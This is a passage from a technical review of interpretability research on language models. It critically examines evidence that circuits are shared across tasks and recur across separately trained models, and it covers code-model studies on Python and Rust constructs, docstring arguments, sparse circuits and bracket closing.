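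Components that appear in only one of two tasks' circuits aren't reliably specific to that task. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by both circuits from those exclusive to one, and ablated each group. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

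Preliminary results for sparse features in Gemma 2 2B resemble those for neurons, so it is unclear whether features offer a better compromise. The mean specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Mean Reuse@50% was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits. The feature ablations do not affect whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, which is up to about half the variance in some layers, so they could miss a recurring mechanism there.

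### Reuse as a way to generalise

Li and Subramani argue that overlap need not be a defect, because a model may learn general operations, such as looking something up in the text, and apply them to many tasks. This would help the model handle new tasks and would also make its circuits overlap. If IOI and Colored Objects share a copying algorithm, for example, neither circuit should be specific to its task when we compare it with the other.

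Three papers report plausible examples of shared circuits. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found a common sub-circuit for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A mechanism specific to months should represent numbers in cycles of 12, but they found features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) connects reuse with performance more directly. It uses a separately located circuit to predict success on individual problems in another format.

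The objection explains why overlap may be useful, but not what the overlapping parts do. Two tasks can use different features of the same MLP block or attention head, which still counts as shared at the component level. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head may change between tasks, in which facts it responds to and in how its output affects later components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads whose outputs represent the task itself. On average, 73% of these heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, and the shared heads produced the same outputs in both cases. By contrast, a head used for different tasks may produce a different output for each.

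Circuits can also overlap because the tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between a symbolic task and a natural-language one, but notes that both end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may combine evidence or merely produce the answer. The same ambiguity affects the colour and science questions in Li and Subramani's study, because all of them are answered with the letter of an option. Their component circuits overlap by 0.46 to 0.86 under relevance patching.

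Even close examination of a head may not show whether it does the same thing in every task. One of the three attention heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B directs about 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It favours digits in addition, truth values and operators' operands in Boolean logic, and names in IOI. This could be a single operation, "fetch the important words", or a general tendency to attend to content that the model uses differently in each task.

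### Counting down to the end

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct follows requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", which require the model to track how many words remain.

The researchers paired prompts that specified different sentence lengths but the same final word. Suppose one prompt specifies 8 words and the other 12, and the model begins both sentences with the same seven words. They stopped the longer sentence after the seventh word and replaced the activation at the token "-word" in its prompt with the one from the 8-word prompt. If the final word, "telescope", now becomes likely as the eighth word, the inserted activation carries the target length. The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect in later layers, so the length information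 must have reached later tokens by then.

In layer 18, only three attention heads carry a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later tokens. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output peaks just before the target length. Each head compares a query, which reflects the current position, with a key, which reflects the target length. For two of the heads, the query and key match most closely when the current position is about equal to the target length.

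The model can also infer a length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of two long strings with those from shorter ones, the model ended the third string at about the shorter length. They also compared the keys for these strings with the keys for requested sentence lengths and for DNA sequences. The keys for a given length in one kind of prompt most resembled those for a proportional length in another, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

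To look for further uses, they built probes from layer 18's attention output at a given distance from the end of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, SHA-256 hashes (which have a fixed length), sequences of coin tosses, lines of haiku, rounded numbers and cells in text tables.

The evidence becomes weaker as the range of tasks grows. Patching shows that the stored length affects the output for sentences and random strings. It doesn't show that the three heads do the counting, because the researchers chose them by the size of their outputs and report no ablation. The similarity of the keys is only observational evidence, and the other five heads that share those keys may use them too. For tweets, hashes and tables, the only evidence is the probe, which reads the whole layer's attention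 output. The researchers also picked the examples by hand from passages with high activations, the kind of evidence that proved misleading for BERT's neurons. A probe that responds to any sign of an approaching ending could produce some of these examples. Hashes are harder to explain this way, because their characters are random and only the count signals the end.

Even so, an overlap score could show only that the same heads matter for sentences and strings, not that they handle a length. The patching experiments tested this directly, and changing the stored length changed the output by the expected amount. The next step would be to combine the tasks by giving the heads the key for a 12-word sentence at the closing mark of a random string. If both tasks use the same subcircuit, the model should end the next string at the length that corresponds to 12 words. Ablating the three heads should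 also disrupt both kinds of counting but not addition, and ablating three other heads from the same layer should disrupt neither kind of counting.

### Telling an algorithm from general machinery

A shared algorithm takes the same kind of information in each task, does the same thing with it and passes on a result that later components use in the same way. General-purpose machinery may be just as necessary, but its role isn't tied to a step that these particular tasks have in common. The two explanations, and a shared answer format, predict different results:

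| Test | Shared algorithm | Shared answer format | General-purpose machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the shared part on a task that has neither the algorithm nor the format | Little damage | Little damage | Heavy damage |
| Change one task's answer format | Overlap remains | Overlap falls | Overlap remains |
| Move an intermediate value from one task to the other | Answer changes as predicted | No predictable change | No predictable change |

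The last test must swap a value from before the model has computed its answer. Otherwise the swap may transfer the finished answer, as it could in the copying experiments with common and rare words. The experimenter must also use the algorithm to predict which answer the swap should produce, since almost any large disturbance will change the output.

In Python, a `for` loop and a list comprehension have different nodes in the syntax tree, but both assign each item of a sequence to a variable in turn. If their circuits overlap heavily, the cause could be this shared step, the keywords `for` and `in`, or components that serve all code. Prompts with the keywords in comments would test whether the keywords cause the overlap, and ablating the shared components on `import` statements would test whether those components serve all code.

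The researcher could use the variable's name as the intermediate value. After `[price for price in prices if`, the model should predict `price`. Suppose the researcher replaces the activation that records this name with the corresponding one from a loop whose variable is `cost`. If the model then predicts `cost`, the comprehension and the loop share a way of retrieving the variable. The researcher should then try the same swap with a function's parameter. If it works there too, the shared part handles variable names in general and is not specific to iteration.

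## Circuits that recur in separately trained models

An import circuit could pass every test so far and still be peculiar to one model. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks tend to develop analogous features and circuits, so such a circuit should be unusual. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the hypothesis for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In*. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four architectures but called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that neurons can seem to match while representing different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector are active on many of the same pictures. To rule this out, researchers would have to find several corresponding features in many models and show that similar weights connect them in each.

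If separately trained models learn the same circuits, researchers could catalogue those circuits in something like a periodic table and look them up in each new model. Otherwise, they have to study every important model from scratch.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

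They tested both versions on small networks that learn the operation of a mathematical group, such as addition modulo 113. In this case, the network turns each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Carrying out the rotations for a and b one after the other adds their angles. The score for each possible answer c is then proportional to

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

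which is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113. Any k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can add up the scores from several values. Other groups offer a similar choice of alternatives, with other matrices in place of these rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues examined two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each (the seed determines a network's initial weights). Every network used this algorithm, but which alternatives it learned varied with the seed. They also trained 50 networks with the same architecture and data to combine rearrangements of five objects. Most often a network learned two alternatives, but some learned more, and networks differed in which ones they learned. This is good evidence for weak universality and against the strong version, because the researchers worked out what each network computed instead of relying on a similarity score. But the tasks are far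 simpler than predicting text.

### Neurons, heads and circuits in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested for something closer to strong universality. They ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron i in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activation correlated with it most strongly. With tens of thousands of candidates, some matches will look good by chance. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the result:

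excess(i) = average over the other models of ( max r(i, j) − max r′(i, j) )

where r is the correlation with neuron j and r′ the correlation with a random mixture. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5, and in GPT-2 small 4.2% did. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

The remaining neurons may still represent shared features. One model may represent a feature with a single neuron while another spreads it over several, and comparing individual neurons would miss the match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features recur up to a rotation of the activation space, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. A rotation has many adjustable parameters, so researchers have to test the match on text they did not use to fit the rotation.

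Correlated activity across models also doesn't show that the neurons affect the models' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that ablating them raised the models' loss. Gurnee and colleagues had found that such neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so a fair control would be to ablate other neurons with equally large weights.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover for the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. But the algorithm stayed the same throughout, with heads that detect the repeated name, inhibit it and copy the other name.

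Tigges and colleagues measured each step by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the same target. The ratio was generally above 50% in all the models that could do the task. This supports a common algorithm, but the rest of each step could still differ between models. They did find that Pythia-160M lacks the heads that detect duplicate tokens in the larger models.

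For attention heads in general, similarity between separately trained models depends on the layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of their small architectures and five copies of each GPT-2 small configuration. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more than others in their layer. A search limited to recurring components would therefore miss some important ones.

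### Common training data and common prompts

Each of these comparisons changed some things and kept others the same:

| Study | What differed between models | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Seed; architecture in some comparisons | The task |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed | Architecture, training data, test text |
| Tigges and colleagues | Size and amount of training | Model family, training data, test prompts |
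| Bali and colleagues | Seed | Architecture, training data, test prompts |

A circuit that recurs because models share training data may not appear in models trained on other data. If the Pile contains many sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, every Pythia model may learn to handle them in the same way, but a model trained on different text might not. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model family. Their checkpoints from a single training run also aren't independent, because each starts from the weights of the one before.

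Testing models on the same prompts can make a circuit appear to recur even when the models share no mechanism. Bali and colleagues found that the similarity between heads fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop follows from how similarity is measured. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention pattern has this entry in common. If two heads each put all their attention on a single token at every position, and never on the same token after the first position, this shared entry alone gives them a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

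### What can correspond between two models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means to say that two models have the same circuit. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott lists five ways in which components can correspond, which for an import circuit might mean:

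| Correspondence | Claim about both models |
|---|---|
| Functional | They have heads that retrieve the module's name |
| Positional | These heads are at a similar depth |
| Developmental | They appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | They receive information from the same kinds of earlier heads |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy corresponding regions of weight space |

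Trott considers functional correspondence the minimal standard and treats other kinds of correspondence as additional evidence. Tigges and colleagues' result on indirect object identification (IOI) shows both functional and relational correspondence, since attention heads with the same functions pass information in the same order across models.

Separately trained models can develop similar attention heads at about the same point in training but in different layers. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but in Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. All the models learned from the same data, which could explain the common timing. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, so the study doesn't establish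 that they have the same effect on the models' predictions.

### Python and Rust in two code models

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam compares models that differ in much more than their seed. The study crosses two programming languages, Python and Rust, with two models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which has 32. The method is the one from CSP-Atlas. Wilam measured the concept fraction, the share of a concept's circuit that is inactive on its checker prompts, for 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, with these averages in per cent:

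| Group | Qwen, Python | DeepSeek, Python | Qwen, Rust | DeepSeek, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular constructs | 31.4 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Other constructs | 9.0 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| Builtins (Python) or objects (Rust) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 |

The two models rank the concepts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get dedicated units, regardless of the model.

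The Python correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because 34 of the 58 concepts are builtins, which have low concept fractions in both models. If every construct ranked above every builtin in both models but the order within each group was random, the expected correlation would be 0.73, higher than the observed one. The correlation may therefore reflect the difference between constructs and builtins rather than similarity on individual constructs. The modular group's concept fraction is more than three times that of other constructs in Qwen but slightly lower than theirs in DeepSeek. A correlation within the 24 constructs would be more informative. The Rust result is stronger because the three groups have similar averages, so differences between them can't explain much of the agreement.

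But both models received the same prompts. If import snippets end in a distinctive way and their checker prompts don't, both models will show a high concept fraction for `import`, whether or not they process import statements in the same way. The linear probes' high accuracy from Qwen's first layer onwards makes this a serious possibility. The probes were also over 97% accurate for constructs with very few concept-only units. Wilam takes this as evidence of a representation below the activity threshold, but a surface difference between the prompts would also make the probes accurate.

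Two controls would help. A classifier given only the last few tokens of each prompt would show how much of the distinction can be made without a language model. Running the prompts through networks with random weights would show how much of the agreement between models comes from the prompts. Measuring Qwen twice with fresh prompts would also help, because a correlation of 0.65 between models means something different if the two Qwen measurements correlate at 0.7 than if they correlate at 0.99.

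Similar training data could explain the agreement too. Wilam describes the models as trained independently on different data, but large code collections probably overlap. Even a correlation free of these problems wouldn't show that units in the two models do the same job, because it doesn't match any unit in Qwen with a unit in DeepSeek. Both models could have many units specific to `import` but use them for different purposes.

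### Where the concept-only units peak

Concept fractions peak around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust in Qwen, but in layers 6 to 7 for both languages in DeepSeek. Wilam gives the gap as 12 to 13 layers for both languages, although these peaks imply 10 to 11 for Rust. The models' different depths don't explain the gap, since the peaks come about two-thirds of the way through Qwen and a fifth of the way through DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that where a concept is processed depends on the model, so layers at the same position in different models don't correspond.

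The activity threshold may have created much of this gap. Wilam applies the same threshold to every layer of both models, counting a unit as active if its output is above 0.5 or below -0.5. An output of that size may be large in one model or layer and small in another. In Qwen's late layers, the circuits include nearly every unit, which forces the concept fraction down. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 990 are active on the concept prompts and 985 on the checker prompts. At most 15 units can be active only on the concept prompts, so the concept fraction cannot exceed 1.5%, whatever the layer computes.

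DeepSeek's circuits for the six modular Python constructs are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, yet its concept fractions peak earlier. If its other circuits are equally small in those earlier layers, the peak is a percentage of very few units. Setting each layer's threshold so that the same share of units is active in every layer would show whether the gap remains.

Wilam also reports that Qwen's circuits for the six modular constructs are large in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's grow gradually from about layer 10. The same threshold could explain this difference, for example if Qwen's early layers produce large outputs on any text. The difference may also be limited to a few concepts, because Wilam gives 88.6% of Python concepts the same growth-pattern label in both models. The six modular constructs get different labels and could account for nearly all of the disagreement.

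The consistency filter removes no units in either model, because every unit that passes the threshold does so on all of a snippet's variations. Wilam takes this as evidence that the units are stable concept detectors. But activations are continuous, so we would expect at least a few units to be just above 0.5 on some variations and just below it on others. Perhaps the variations hardly differ at the last token, where Wilam records the activity, or perhaps the software averages the activations across variations before applying the threshold. In either case, fifty variations would provide little more evidence than one.

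Wilam's code release, *Atlas2x2*, includes 39 tests that check the published numbers against stored results. The tests confirm the calculations made after the extraction, but not the extraction itself. The release lists masks and summary tables, not raw activations, so investigating the filter would probably require running the models again. The original extraction took about 24 GPU-hours.

### Sharing between Python and Rust

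Within each model, Wilam also tested whether equivalent constructs in the two languages use the same units. The sharing fraction is the number of concept-only units in common divided by the size of the smaller set, averaged over layers:

| Role | Same keywords in both languages? | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | yes | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | yes | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | yes | 50.3% | 17.7% |
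| Type definition | no | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | yes | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | no | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | no | 14.9% | 3.8% |

Wilam counts a pair as shared above 10%, so all seven pairs qualify in DeepSeek and six qualify in Qwen. Average sharing is almost twice as high in DeepSeek, but the pairs rank similarly in both models.

The 10% limit is not clearly based on chance overlap. If the larger set contains 30% of a layer's units, a random smaller set would share 30% of its members with it on average. DeepSeek's higher numbers could therefore reflect larger sets. Comparing mismatched constructs, such as Python's `for` and Rust's `use`, would give a proper baseline.

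The ranking also tracks whether the keywords match. In Qwen, all four pairs with the same keywords, such as `for` and `if`, share more than the three pairs with different ones. In DeepSeek, type definition is the only exception. Checker prompts remove units that respond to `for` in a comment or string, but not units that respond to `for` wherever it is part of the code. The Rust line `impl Display for Point` can test for this because it uses `for` without a loop. If the units common to Python and Rust loops are also active on this line, they respond to the word rather than to iteration.

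Wilam concludes that Rust has stronger representations in general, because Rust's average concept fraction is 2.9 times Python's in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Much of this gap comes from Python's builtins. Without them and the Rust objects, the ratios fall to about 1.7 and 1.5.

Wilam finds an apparent cluster of nine concepts related to Rust's type system in Qwen, but not in DeepSeek. At layer 14, Qwen's units for these concepts overlap by 0.535 on average, compared with 0.112 for random groups of concepts. This comparison overstates the evidence for the cluster. Wilam identified the candidate groups by clustering the same data, so at least some of them should overlap more than random groups.

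### Ablating the units for seven constructs

The results so far record activity, but Wilam also ablated concept-only units in Qwen on Python code. For each construct, Wilam set these units to zero in one layer and measured the change in the target token's log-probability. The score is the change on concept prompts minus the change on checker prompts, so a negative score means ablation did more harm to real uses of the construct than to checker prompts. The control ablates the same number of randomly chosen units.

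| Construct | Units | Layer | Score | Random control | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `while` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
| Function definition | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `for` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
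| `break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

The effects are small. A score of −0.054 means that the probability fell by about 5% more on import statements than on checker prompts, relative to its original value. For example, it might fall from 50% to 47% on import statements and stay the same on checker prompts.

The random controls are within 0.01 of zero for the four smallest sets, but range from −0.066 to +0.066 for the three largest. `try` and `while` pass by a wide margin mainly because their controls moved in the opposite direction. `break` fails because its control moved in the same direction and by more than its score. Wilam suggests that the model relies on general context for this rare token, but random variation could explain the failure just as well, and it could also explain the two large passes. Wilam reports one control value per construct and no measure of spread, so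 we can't tell how unusual any of the scores are. `import` has the best evidence, with the strongest effect and a control close to zero.

Two features of the design favour the concept-only units over any random set. First, these units are by definition active on the concept prompts and not on the checker prompts, so setting them to zero usually removes more activation on the concept prompts. We would expect somewhat more harm there even if the units had no special role. Subtracting the same fixed amount from each unit on both kinds of prompt would avoid this imbalance. Second, Wilam reports each score at the layer with the strongest effect. If the layer for the random sets wasn't chosen in the same way, the comparison is biased in favour of the concept-only units.

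Wilam calls the result a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, that means one injury impairs task A but not task B, while another impairs B but not A. The equivalent here would require a second experiment in which ablating units that respond only to the keyword harms performance on the checker prompts more. Without it, the four passes are single dissociations with a random control. The test also doesn't compare constructs with one another, so the `import` units might matter just as much for `while`.

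All seven results come from one of the four combinations of model and language. Wilam left out DeepSeek because its circuits build up gradually and have no clear peak layer, so testing them would require ablating several layers together. The agreement between the two models therefore has no causal support yet. To test whether their `import` units correspond functionally, a researcher could choose the units and layers in both models with one set of prompts, then ablate them on new prompts with different templates, using many random sets of units for comparison. If ablating the `import` units harmed module-name predictions in both Qwen and DeepSeek, but not predictions after `while`, the units would correspond functionally, even if they were in very different layers.

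## Circuits for particular behaviours in code models

Wilam describes circuits by starting from syntactic constructs and the units active on them. In other studies of code models, researchers start from a behaviour, such as closing a bracket or repeating an argument's name, and look for the components that produce it. Such a behaviour usually has a right answer at a known position, so they can use ablation and patching from the start.

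### Argument names in docstrings

An early example is the docstring circuit, which researchers found in 2023 in a four-layer transformer trained on English and Python. The model has attention heads but no MLP blocks. Its task is to continue a docstring that lists a function's arguments:

```
def send(self, host, port, user, mode):
    """Open a link.

    :param host: remote name
    :param port: number
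    :param
```

The next word should be `user`. The model predicts such names correctly about 75% of the time even when they are random words, so it can't be relying on which names usually go together.

The model could find the answer in at least three ways. It could look up `port` in the definition and take the name after it, count the `:param` lines and take the third argument, or rule out the names already used and take the earliest one left. The researchers who found the circuit were fairly sure that the model does the first two to some degree. To isolate the first, they gave the definition extra arguments that the docstring skips. If the definition reads `self, key, host, port, user, mode`, counting lines gives `port` and ruling out used names gives `key`, so only the first method gives `user`. The model answered 56% of these harder prompts correctly, compared with 17% for guessing.

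The researchers then changed the answer, the earlier names in the definition, or the names in the docstring, and used patching to trace each piece of information separately. In the example, the circuit works as follows (head 1.4 is head 4 in layer 1, counting from zero):

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about `port` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to `user`. The position of `user` now records which name came before it.
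2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. From the last `param`, it attends to the word that followed the previous `param`, and so brings information about `port` to the end of the prompt.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match between these two records to attend to `user` and copy it to the output.

The researchers kept these four heads and four supporting ones, patched corrupted activations into the rest, and measured 42% accuracy. Keeping three more heads raised accuracy to 58%, slightly above the full model's. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The eight heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, and some other heads lower accuracy. These results are consistent with the circuit later failing Shi and colleagues' equivalence test.

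Head 1.4 behaves differently depending on the current token. At `param` it acts as an induction head, at a comma it attends to the last few tokens, and at most other words it attends only to the beginning-of-text marker. Later work on 5,000 prompts from the training data found many more patterns in the same head, so two circuits that both contain it may use it differently.

### Training a model with few connections

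Even a single head can be hard to interpret in an ordinary model, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened this limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than heads: single neurons, single channels within a head, and single points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

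Gao and colleagues wrote 20 Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they learned a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. The same mask applies to all prompts and token positions, and each removed node is fixed at its average activation over the training data. They also rescaled the pruned model's output scores because its confidence was often badly calibrated, but they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

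One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. The first MLP block turns the opening quote into two signals. One is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening quote from the end of the string.
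3. The same head copies the second signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which quote the model predicts.

This search ensures that the circuit is sufficient, because the mask has to reach the target loss with everything else ablated. Gao and colleagues tested necessity separately by ablating only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks fell sharply. Ablating a dozen randomly chosen nodes would be too easy a control. It would be more informative to ablate each task's circuit and measure performance on the other 19 tasks.

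On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on training text. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between two retained nodes has a non-zero weight, so a circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. But having fewer edges is also a real advantage, because a researcher has far fewer connections to explain.

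### Nesting depth or bracket density?

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A later head produces `]]` if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues describe the average as the list's nesting depth, but it also depends on the length of the text. With invented numbers:

| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average |
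|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 20 | 0.050 |
| Nested, short | 2 | 20 | 0.100 |
| Nested, long | 2 | 60 | 0.033 |

With a cut-off of 0.075, the model would close both short lists correctly and the long one incorrectly. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found it in the full model, which wrongly predicted `]` at the end of long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. When a comment with unmatched opening brackets came before a flat list, the model made the opposite error and predicted `]]`.

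These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its score on the original task, because they concern new text and the intact model. They also show that a circuit can be real while its name is partly a dataset artefact. On short lists of similar length, depth and density rise together, so the task can't separate them. A parser can compute the true depth of any list, so a researcher can vary depth and length independently from the start.

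### Limits of the sparse circuits

Mean ablation is a lenient test of sufficiency. A stricter test is to replace a node's activation with any value it takes on other text, which should do no harm if the node is irrelevant. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and they acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by that standard. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), reproduced their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the full model's computations. A small circuit is therefore not necessarily a faithful one, because using a mask to find the smallest adequate set of nodes may select a shortcut that the intact model hardly uses.

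A circuit for one task is also little evidence of what its parts do elsewhere. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this by trying to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of on one task.

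The evidence that dense models contain the same circuits is preliminary. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing four-layer dense model. They then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply, although the string had opened with a double quote. A similar experiment with a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

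In both cases, the researchers chose the node by hand and trained the two models to correspond. The results show that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form researchers can edit, but not that it computes the answer with the same steps as the sparse model. Training a sparse model from scratch isn't a practical alternative for large models, because it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability.

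### Sound and faulty heads for closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven ordinary dense models on closing parentheses in code. Each prompt consists of a comment such as `#print the string 454` and an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(454`, which the model should complete with `)))`. The task has four versions, which require one to four closing parentheses. Each answer is a single token in all seven models, so the task is a choice among four tokens. All the models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses. When it was four, the four GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama 2 7B 1%, Pythia-6.9B 83% and CodeLlama-7B 87%.

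To find which components help, the researchers converted the output of each attention head and MLP neuron directly into scores for the next token. A component was correct on a prompt if it scored the right answer at least as high as the other three. They say a component implements a "sound mechanism" if it was correct on at least 70% of prompts in more than one version, and treat less reliable components as "faulty".

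The requirement of more than one version is essential because a head that favours `)))` on every prompt is always right on the third version without computing anything. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% on exactly one version, six on two and one on all four. The head that succeeded on all four was almost 100% accurate, better than the full model's average of 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. A single MLP neuron can succeed on at most two versions, because it can only add or subtract one fixed pattern of scores.

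Rai and colleagues then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on the third and fourth versions from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads had a similar effect in every model except GPT-2 small, which still failed on the fourth version. Strengthening the same heads didn't reduce accuracy on the first two versions, so the improvement can't come from a general push towards longer answers.

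The paper concludes that the models fail because faulty components outweigh sound ones. Its experiment shows that a useful signal was present but too weak. It doesn't establish that the faulty components cause the failures, because the intervention leaves them unchanged. Weakening only those components, with matched random heads weakened as a control, would test this directly.

The study also compared these heads with those that activation patching ranks as most important. Amplifying the heads ranked highest by patching worked in models with more than a billion parameters but not in smaller ones. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying five of them along with the ten best heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. All five operate at earlier token positions and can affect the answer only through later components. Amplifying such a head may disturb those components even if the circuit needs the head at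 normal strength, so amplification isn't a fair test of whether a head belongs to a circuit. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so success with one set doesn't show that it is the only mechanism.

Rai and colleagues checked for side effects by strengthening 20 heads and running HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama-7B solved one problem fewer, Pythia-6.9B one more and Llama 2 7B nine more. These results suggest that strengthening the heads does little general damage, but they don't show whether the heads track parentheses in ordinary code.

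The prompts don't settle this either, because only the three-digit number varies within a version. No parenthesis closes before the end, so the number of unclosed parentheses always equals the number of opening ones, and it rises with the number of `str` tokens and the length of the prompt. The head could be tracking any of these. The line `print(str(7), str(str(454` would help to separate them. It has four opening parentheses but only three are unclosed, so a head that counts opening parentheses would favour `))))` and one that counts unclosed ones would favour `)))`. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect of their method.

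### Measuring a preference for Python

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, look for a circuit behind a broader behaviour. Code models tend to write Python when a prompt doesn't specify a language, and the October 2026 preprint asks whether a small group of components is responsible. A Python prompt in its main dataset looks like this:

```
# language: python
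def add(a, b):
    return a + b
# language: python
```

The matching Rust prompt has the same function in Rust and the tag `// language: rust`. The model has to begin a new function after the last line. For a prompt x, the metric is

Δ(x) = Σ p(t | x) over target tokens − Σ p(t | x) over Python tokens

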